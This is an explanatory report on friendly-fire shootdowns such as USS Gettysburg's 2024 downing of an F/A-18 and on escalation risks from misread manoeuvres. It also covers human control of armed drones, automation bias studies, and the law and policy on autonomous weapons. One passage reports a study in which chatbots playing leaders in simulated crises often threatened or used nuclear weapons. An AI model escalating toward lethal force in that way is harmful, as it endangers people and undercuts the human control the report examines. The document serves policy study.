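On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and fired at another. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile deactivated before it reached its target.

The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier and then spent hours defending itself against drones and missiles. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over in the Gettysburg's control room and did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning. The returning fighters appeared as unknown contacts. The watch team mistook them for enemy anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

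Other equipment was unreliable too. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reported that Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, failed intermittently and that an aircraft helping to monitor the area had radar problems. Someone under fire radioed for the shooting to stop.

Faulty equipment was only part of the explanation. Investigators found that the crew should have recognized the jets as friendly from several other pieces of information. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they concluded the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given the information available. That is a much harsher judgement than Fogarty's on the Vincennes.

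According to Janes, the Navy also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) described a longer pattern of rushed training and equipment failures. The Navy later spent $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

### Two cases in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*.

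The details are still preliminary. Early reports pointed to missiles fired from the ground. Unnamed sources later said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, but officials had not confirmed this when Ryan wrote *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. One source said the Kuwaitis had seen the jets on radar flying towards them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026).

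If so, the direction of flight was weak evidence, since friendly fighters defending Kuwait could easily fly towards Kuwaiti forces too. High speed would not have proved that the jets were friendly either, because Iran was also using crewed aircraft. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three as losses to friendly fire. That supports the broad explanation, but does not show why the Kuwaitis fired or whether their IFF worked.

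Even less information is available about the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected and was in good condition. It was unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet, and a full investigation was continuing (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed American official confirmed that US forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*).

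According to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, Iran's military said that another F-16 had fired on the US jet after misidentifying it. Central Command has confirmed that the other aircraft was American but has not confirmed its type. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that the crew misidentified the F-16, or that they aimed at a real threat and their weapon followed the wrong aircraft.

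Either explanation is plausible because American pilots there have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, which makes it hard to tell aircraft apart. An official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said near misses with friendly fire were common.

### Where each case went wrong

| Case | Phase of flight | Time available | What the sensors showed | What people believed | The machine's role |
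|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing after take-off | Under 4 minutes for the captain | A climbing aircraft with an ordinary code | A descending F-14 | Recorded the flight correctly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Descending to base | About 1 minute | A descending track with no IFF reply | A missile attacking the battery | Classified the aircraft wrongly |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Climbing after take-off | Probably under 1 minute | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | A threat approaching Tehran | Displayed false bearings after a setup error |
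| F/A-18, 2024 | Returning to its carrier | A few minutes | Unknown contacts, with IFF faulty | Anti-ship missiles | Failed to show that the jets were friendly |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 (preliminary) | On a combat mission; exact phase unclear | Not public | Jets flying towards Kuwaiti forces, according to one source | Probably an Iranian attack | Not public |
| F-16, December 2026 (preliminary) | On a mission near the Strait of Hormuz | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

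In all four investigated cases, the aircraft had just taken off or was returning to land. Recognising navigational intent could have helped to rule out hostile intent, as with the fighter joining an approach behind a drone. The Vincennes crew needed to recognise a normal climb along an air route, and the Patriot crew needed to recognise a normal descent to an air base.

The crew of the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 after misreading correct measurements from their computer. In Kuwait, a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado after accepting their computer's incorrect classification, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. The Vincennes crew might have avoided their mistake by trusting the computer more, and the Patriot crew by trusting it less.

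The difference is partly in how the aircraft were labelled. Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed accurately but did not identify the type of aircraft, and Crowe noted that its makers had never advertised that it could. People labelled the airliner "assumed enemy" and "F-14". The Patriot's computer assigned its own label, and the crew had little information to check it against.

An independent check could have helped in both cases. On the Vincennes, this required only a look at the altitude on a nearby console. The Patriot crew needed information from outside the battery, or enough time to see the flight path change. Extra time alone might not have been enough for the Vincennes crew, who interpreted later evidence as confirming what they already believed.

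A person decided to fire in the four investigated cases, and nothing published about the other two suggests that a machine did, so these cases do not show how a drone would perform if it decided alone. A drone's software would not panic or mishear a shouted altitude, but it could still use a label that someone else had entered wrongly, receive data from a misaligned radar, or apply rules as broad as the Patriot's.

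Software that infers intent could also make new mistakes. Iran Air 655 was flying at 383 knots, nearly twice as fast as any airliner in the Indian classifier's simulated data, so the classifier might have labeled it a fighter.

A list of disasters also doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out the occasions when people correctly held fire. In the month before the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one nearby control area in one week that July. The loss of one airliner could therefore be counted as one mistake in 150 challenges or one in several thousand flights. Both figures would be misleading, because the only reason for choosing that month is that a disaster followed it.

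The list also leaves out the opposite error, in which people fail to stop a real attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. Fogarty included that attack among the reasons Rogers decided to fire.

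## How a misread manoeuvre can escalate between states

In most of those mistaken shootdowns, the force that fired was already fighting or expecting an attack. Rival air forces also meet in peacetime, often over international waters. A misread manoeuvre during one of these encounters could start a conflict.

### From a turn to a crisis

In a hypothetical example, a surveillance drone is flying through international airspace along a rival's coast, and a fighter approaches on its left to inspect it. The drone detects a third aircraft ahead and turns left to avoid it, towards the fighter. The fighter's pilot has not seen the third aircraft and thinks the drone is trying to ram the fighter. The pilot drops back and locks radar onto the drone. The drone's operators receive a radar warning and report that the fighter is about to shoot, and their government has to decide how to respond.

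The pilot mistook harmless navigational intent for hostile intent, but something could have stopped the sequence at every step.

| Link | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous manoeuvre | The drone turns the other way, or its operators announce the turn by radio |
| Hostile reading | The pilot learns about the third aircraft |
| Defensive move | The pilot moves away instead of taking up a firing position |
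| The other side's reading of that move | The operators realise that their own drone's turn caused it |
| Governments' decision | Leaders have time, a working phone line, or no deaths to answer for |

If each of the four steps after the turn had a one in ten chance of following the previous one, one such turn in 10,000 would end in retaliation. In a crisis, all four steps become more likely at once, because crews expect an attack and leaders are under pressure to respond. If each step had a one in two chance, one turn in 16 would end in retaliation.

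*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that few major wars have begun with a misread manoeuvre. It argues that the risk between the United States and China is higher than one would expect from history, because the two countries disagree about which airspace is international, have rarely used their military phone links, and would each gain a large advantage by striking first.

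### Why close interceptions are hard to read

Air forces intercept foreign aircraft to identify them, which means flying close. In April 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter flew close enough to an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea to trigger its emergency systems and disable its autopilot. In another interception, a Su-27 passed in front of the British aircraft six times and came within six metres of its nose, according to the UK government's *RAF aircraft dangerously intercepted by Russian jets over Black Sea*. The crew completed their flight, and Britain protested to the Russian embassy.

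A pilot who flies close to another aircraft or blocks its path may be ordering it to leave, harassing its crew, or getting into position to attack. The distance is the same whatever the pilot intends, and it is always dangerous. A drone that lost its autopilot would have nobody on board to take the controls.

Radar is ambiguous too. Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025) explains that switching a fighter's radar from its usual sweep to fire-control mode lets it track one aircraft precisely enough to guide a weapon. With older radars, the switch sets off an unmistakable alarm in the other cockpit. Newer radars can steer several narrow beams electronically, so they can guide a missile while still appearing to search. According to The Aviationist's *Chinese J-15s ‘Lock On’ JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025), the first clear warning may come from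 the missile's own radar, seconds before impact. Pilots therefore have to rely more on distance, closing speed and where the other aircraft's nose is pointing, which are much the same cues that would make the Indian classifier label a fighter joining a landing approach as hostile.

According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025), a J-15 from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning intermittently directed its radar at a Japanese F-15 southeast of Okinawa on 6 December 2025, from about 16:32 to 16:35, and a J-15 did the same to a different F-15 from about 18:37 to 19:08. The aircraft were too far apart to see each other, according to Adnkronos' *Chinese Military Aircraft Targets ASDF Jets with Radar* (2025).

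China's navy said it had announced its training areas in advance and that Japanese aircraft had repeatedly harassed the exercise. In a second statement, the Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) replied that a Chinese ship had told a Japanese ship only that flight training was about to start, not where. It added that the F-15s had not used their own radars against the Chinese jets. China rejected Japan's protest and lodged its own in both capitals, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Japan’s Accusation of Chinese Naval Carrier-Based Aircraft* (2025).

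The Japanese statements do not name the radar mode. Their English versions say "illuminated", which The Aviationist interpreted as "lock-on". The Japanese pilots continued their mission for half an hour without responding in kind, which stopped the escalation at the third step.

### What governments did after a collision or a shot

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, describes an encounter a few days earlier in which the Chinese jet came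 so close that its pilot held up a piece of paper with an e-mail address for the Americans to read. That was clearly not an attack, but flying that close left almost no room for error.

The governments never agreed on who caused the collision. The crew went home after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. Washington did not accept blame for the collision, so each government could describe the letter differently at home.

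On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. One fighter then struck the drone, which crashed into the sea. The United States protested but did not respond with force. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) points out that these manoeuvres would have broken the US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But extending the agreement to drones might not have helped. Shugart's earlier report for CNAS concluded that such rules help states avoid accidents but cannot stop a state that is willing to break them.

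A misunderstanding can also arise within one side. In September 2022, a Russian Su-27 released a missile near an unarmed British surveillance aircraft. Moscow called it a technical malfunction, according to Daily Sabah's *Russian jets ‘dangerously’ intercepted UK spy plane over Black Sea*. A year later, *Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British spy plane last fall* (Lawless, 2023) described a BBC report that intercepted communications suggested the shot was deliberate. The pilot had apparently taken an ambiguous message from a ground controller as permission to fire. The missile missed, and the official explanation made it easier for both governments to avoid treating the incident as an attack.

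A government may have to explain a drone flight that nobody intended. In May 2026, a Romanian F-16 serving with NATO shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026), Estonia's defence minister thought the drone was probably meant for targets in Russia, and Western officials had blamed earlier stray drones on likely Russian jamming. Ukraine apologised the same day. An apology works less well between rivals, who have less reason to believe it.

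### Whether losing a drone escalates less

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it had not. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites, then cancelled them after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he called disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. Trump also said a crew would have made a big difference, but the United States still came close to striking.

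Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the idea with 28 people who had military experience. They worked in seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams learned that it was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar aircraft whose crew of four had all died.

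None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had favoured strikes anyway, the chance of this split would have been 1 in 35. An Army colonel in one of the other games said "The gloves are off," while the drone teams joked about sending the enemy a bill.

In the games, losing the crewed aircraft also meant four deaths, so the effect of the deaths was mixed with the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. A survey of 158 American officers helped to separate the two. Officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued, than to the loss of a drone. Russia's responses to Turkey in 2015 also fit this pattern. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian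 jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys.

This is fairly good evidence that losing one drone provokes less retaliation than losing one crew, but it does not show that drones make conflict less likely overall. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said that leaders may start more confrontations when they have no personnel at risk. Rivals may also be more willing to shoot down a drone. If a lost drone were a fifth as likely as a lost crew to cause a retaliatory strike, but rivals shot down five times as many drones as crewed aircraft, the number of retaliatory strikes would not change.

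The restraint also applies only when a state loses a drone. If a drone misread a manoeuvre and killed a fighter pilot, the pilot's government would be responding to a death.

### When both sides use software

Suppose two drones meet over the sea, and each one's software starts with a 1% probability that the other is hostile. One turns towards the other to get a better view. The second drone's software treats this as a warning sign and turns the drone to face the first, whose software treats that turn as a warning sign too. The drones keep responding to each other with closer approaches and radar locks.

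Suppose the designers assumed that a hostile drone would respond threateningly 90% of the time and a harmless one 9% of the time. Each threatening response then multiplies the odds of hostility by 10, so four in a row raise the first drone's estimate of the chance that the other is hostile from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99%. If each drone reacts in one second, the first receives a new response every two seconds and passes a 95% firing threshold after eight seconds, too soon for a remote pilot who needs 10 seconds to decide.

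Neither drone set out to attack. The error is in the 9%, which might be right for a harmless drone that nobody has approached, but this one was responding to a threat. If 75% of harmless drones would respond in the same way, each response multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and four of them raise the probability to just 2%. The software should therefore ask how likely the response is *given what its own drone just did*:

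odds multiplier = P(response | hostile, own action) / P(response | harmless, own action)

To estimate the second probability, an air force would need to know how its rival's drones react when approached, which the rival has good reason to keep secret.

Keating and others compare this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index fell nearly 9% within minutes. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) calls the military version a "flash war". The market recovered in less than an hour, helped by an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, but no shared authority could impose such a pause on two rival air forces.

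### What the wargames found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore what happens when machines make decisions at their own speed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a future in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four countries had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

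The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show the other side their resolve, but more autonomy left less time to correct a misunderstanding. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

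RAND called the study exploratory. A single game shows that a chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would occur, and the people running the game decided how its imaginary machines behaved.

Stanford University's Hoover Institution has since run games about a crisis between the United States and China. In one that Keating joined in 2025, players on the Chinese side could switch on an AI system to coordinate their ships' defences. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group chose to keep a human in the loop, but the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans. The malfunction was scripted, so the game tested how people handle such an accident and could not show how likely one is.

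*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models playing the experts' roles in a US-China crisis. The humans and models made broadly similar choices but differed in important details, so the models were not a reliable substitute for people. Keating describes a King's College London study in which chatbots often threatened or used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, though other researchers have made models more restrained by changing their instructions. A chatbot playing a national leader is a poor guide to how a drone's flight software would behave.

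Wargames with human players have limits too. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks because nobody will die, and that a game compresses a crisis into a short time. Those teams also faced no live opponent, so nobody could misread their response.

### The case for steady software

Software could also make an encounter safer. CNAS suggests that uncrewed systems might make better and less emotional decisions. A drone does not get angry when a fighter cuts across its nose. Because it has no crew to lose, its designers could program it to fly away and never fire in self-defence.

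This argument is strongest for a drone that its operators can accept losing. A drone that always leaves doesn't need to infer hostile intent, so the benefit comes mostly from the restrained rule. If the drone has to defend a ship or a crewed aircraft, leaving may not be acceptable, and how well it infers intent matters again.

Consistency has a drawback too, because every drone with the same software could make the same mistake, while two frightened crews may make different ones. CNAS also notes that a rival might deliberately provoke a drone to learn how it reacts. The Japanese pilots showed that people do not always panic.

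### Rules and signals for meeting in the air

The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, reduced the number and severity of collisions between their navies without ending them. The United States and China agreed similar rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, and in 2015 added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. According to Shugart, the 2014 rules tell commanders not to shine lasers at people, but do not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The rules for avoiding collisions in the air are ambiguous when one aircraft is a drone, and give little guidance when both are.

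The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also sets standard signals for intercepting civil aircraft. By day, the interceptor flies slightly above and ahead of the other aircraft, normally on its left, and rocks its wings. It then turns slowly onto the heading the other aircraft should take. The other pilot rocks the wings in reply and follows. If the interceptor breaks away in an abrupt climbing turn, the other aircraft may proceed. The interceptor's pilot should also try to make radio contact on the emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz.

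A drone can rock its wings to answer an interceptor, but it may not detect the interceptor's signal. A remote pilot sees only what the cameras cover, and a camera pointed at the ground will not show a fighter beside the left wing. A fast jet may be unable to stay alongside a slow drone and may have to make repeated passes, which look like harassment. If the control link fails, the drone will probably continue on its stored route, and the interceptor's pilot could mistake this for a refusal to comply. Software might recognise the signals from video and answer them, but it is unclear whether any military drone does this today.

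CNAS proposed radio frequencies on which crewed aircraft could contact drones, a ban on blinding drones' navigation sensors, and a way to announce that a drone is out of control. It tested these proposals with the Hoover Institution in a game in which the United States and China sent large numbers of drones into a crisis in the South China Sea. The proposals looked less useful once a crisis was under way, because either side might set them aside. But in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), Shugart said the United States should adopt such rules even if China does not. It would give up little, since it would probably program its drones to behave that way anyway.

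Any agreement would also depend on what each side can check. Another air force can observe a drone's lights, movements and ADS-B broadcasts, but it cannot easily tell whether a person or software is flying the drone, or what would make it fire.

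## Who decides: human control, law and limits built into the aircraft

Other states cannot observe what would make a drone fire, so they have to rely largely on what its owner says. By early December 2026, at least four types of jet drone had fired air-to-air missiles in publicised tests. The public accounts are clearer about what each aircraft launched than about who decided to launch it.

### What armed drones have done so far

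The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It plans to buy more than 150 of the first designs before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Turkey's Baykar and Boeing's Australian branch have built similar aircraft, which fired weapons in tests before the US drones did. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* describes both tests.

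| Drone | Date | Missile's target | Who approved the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | 28 November 2025 | An aerial target, destroyed | Unclear |
| MQ-28A Ghost Bat (Australia) | 8 December 2025 | A flying drone, destroyed | A person on another aircraft, according to Boeing |
| YFQ-44A (US) | July 2026 | A digital target | A human operator |
| YFQ-42A (US) | November 2026 | A digital target | A human operator, under the programme's rules |

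In Boeing's account of the Australian test, the crew of an F/A-18F fighter tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the drone to engage it.

A digital target exists only as data. The YFQ-44A's missile was also inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in Stassis (2026), *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The American tests therefore showed that the drones could release a missile in flight on command, while the Turkish and Australian tests also showed that a missile could hit a target. In all four tests, the organisers supplied the target. None of the drones had to pick out an attacker in crowded airspace, so the tests provide very little evidence of how well software can recognise hostile intent.

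Accounts of how much the software did also differ. The Air Force's statement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. It also quotes a general as saying that the drones can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* goes further, saying that the software sought out the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, and that a person gave only the order to fire. But it also calls the missile live, and a drone's radar cannot detect a target that exists only as data.

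The Air Force's two statements are compatible if the operator chooses the target and orders the shot, and the software then works out the details. How much the operator decides depends on how wide the parameters are. An operator who permits the aircraft to fire at one particular track within the next ten seconds is still making the decision, but one who permits it to fire at anything that fits a description, anywhere in a large area, for the next hour leaves most of the decision to the software.

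According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, both American drones are due to join an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. This may be a more informative test, as it should show how the drones operate alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft.

### Approval, veto and preset limits

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the drone signals what it is about to do and does it unless a person intervenes. In a third arrangement, a person sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and the drone acts alone within them.

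The earlier timing examples show how much time each arrangement leaves for a decision. After subtracting the time needed for tracking and turning, 65 seconds remain in the example with two fast jets, and 7 seconds remain in the example with a light aircraft near an airfield. The veto figures below assume that designers chose countdowns of 10 and 3 seconds.

| Arrangement | Two fast jets | Light aircraft near an airfield | If the person does not answer |
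|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Up to 65 s | Up to 7 s | The drone does not act |
| Supervision with a veto | 10 s | 3 s | The drone acts |
| Action within preset limits | 0 s | 0 s | The drone acts |

A remote pilot cannot reliably approve an avoiding turn within seven seconds, so a drone near an airfield should make those turns by itself, just as its automatic landing system already controls its descent. An unnecessary turn usually does little harm, but a mistaken missile launch could kill everyone on an airliner, so for weapons the last column matters more than the number of seconds.

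Suppose one operator supervises four drones, and all four label an aircraft hostile at once. If each label takes 8 seconds to check, a 10-second veto gives the operator time to check only one, and the other three drones fire without review. Under an approval rule, the operator could check all four in 32 seconds, well within the 65 seconds available. Giving each operator more drones therefore weakens a veto much faster than it weakens an approval rule.

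If an enemy jams the link to a drone that needs a person's approval to fire, the drone cannot fire. If the drone fires after a countdown unless a person vetoes it, jamming removes the person's one means of stopping it. Designers could program the countdown to stop whenever the link drops, but jamming would then disable the weapon, and the veto system would lose its main military advantage.

Preset limits let a commander decide in advance, at a calmer moment and perhaps with hours to think, but the information behind the decision goes out of date. An airliner cruising at 240 metres per second covers 29 kilometres in two minutes, so an area that was empty when the commander set the limits may have an airliner in it when the drone fires.

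### When people defer to the software

Sixty-five seconds helps only if the person uses that time to check the label. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken.

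Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used a guide to features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each plane was their own country's or an enemy's.

Participants began with five practice rounds, without time pressure, and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they answered, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and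 training. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Holding other factors constant, the researchers estimated a rate of 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it.

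Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

These figures measure how much people relied on advice, which is not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Military operators should be much better at the task, and they would face consequences that a survey cannot reproduce.

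Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimated, using a statistical model, that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time in easier rounds where the AI was wrong, compared with 18% for the survey group.

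Those rates probably understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore could not be misled. If first answers were right as often as in practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the others), wrong advice changed a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the others. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which appears to count people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

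The cadets had more training and knew more about AI, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish which of these differences, if either, protected them. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did. The test could not measure what happens when software fails to raise an alarm.

Still, the cadets' rate gives a rough idea of how much human approval might help. Suppose a person reviews every hostile label from the 95% accurate classifier in the earlier base-rate example, then confirms all the correct labels and 8.3% of the incorrect ones.

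| | Airfield | Combat zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft confirmed as hostile | 95 | 95,000 |
| Harmless aircraft confirmed as hostile | 4,150 | 3,735 |
| **Share of confirmed labels that are right** | **2%** | **96%** |

In the combat zone, human review raises the share of correct labels from 68% to 96%, just above the 95% threshold for firing in the earlier example. Near the airfield, it raises the share from 0.2% to 2%, far below that threshold. This calculation favors human review, because the cadets had a picture of the aircraft to check. An operator who sees only the word "hostile" on a screen has no independent evidence, so requiring their approval adds delay but little protection.

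### What the law requires before a shot

The US military's standing rules of engagement, whose public version dates from 2005, require commanders to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The threatened use of force must be imminent, though not necessarily immediate. When time and circumstances permit, forces should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. A classifier's label can help a commander judge intent, but it is only an estimate, and the commander still has to decide whether the other aircraft has demonstrated hostile intent.

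It is less clear whether self-defence covers a drone with nobody on board. The state that owns the drone, rather than the machine itself, may have a right to protect its forces and property. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that an attack on a single military ship could justify self-defence, but it did not say how this would apply to a drone. Any force would also have to be necessary and proportionate, and killing a pilot to save a drone that could have flown away would be hard to defend on either ground.

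After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, governments added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under the article, states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when intercepting them. The article does not change states' rights under the United Nations Charter, so a government might claim self-defence against a hijacked airliner. National law can be stricter. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people aboard.

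Article 3 *bis* gives little protection against misidentification. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were firing at a fighter, and a drone that mislabelled an airliner would make the same mistake.

In wartime, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to check that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If they are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as an airliner, they must presume that it is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

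This presumption conflicts with the Indian classifier's rules, which can label a possible airliner hostile. A lawful system would have to treat that uncertainty as a reason to keep checking. None of these legal rules gives a percentage at which doubt ends, so a commander who sets a firing threshold of 95% or 99% is making a legal judgement as well as a technical one.

What is feasible also depends on the design. A person with 65 seconds can ask another radar operator or try the radio, but a three-second veto is too short for either. Lack of time to check would be a weak excuse for a state that chose the shorter countdown.

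### US policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander who sets careful limits before a mission could satisfy the directive without approving each shot.

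The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. Such weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts some operator-supervised systems from this requirement, including ones that defend deployed drones against equipment. The US government therefore expects that it may use such systems to protect uncrewed aircraft, though it is unclear whether a piloted fighter counts as equipment.

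The text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires that operators have transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an updated directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum says that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to supervising a system than to approving each shot.

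NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may eventually require complete autonomy. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter leaves that practice in place but shows that some planners expect it to change.

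*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should also cover the software that coordinates weapons. This matters for intent recognition because software on a ground computer could label an aircraft hostile, choose a drone to attack it and send the order. The drone would only follow instructions, so an inspection of the drone alone would miss the most important decision.

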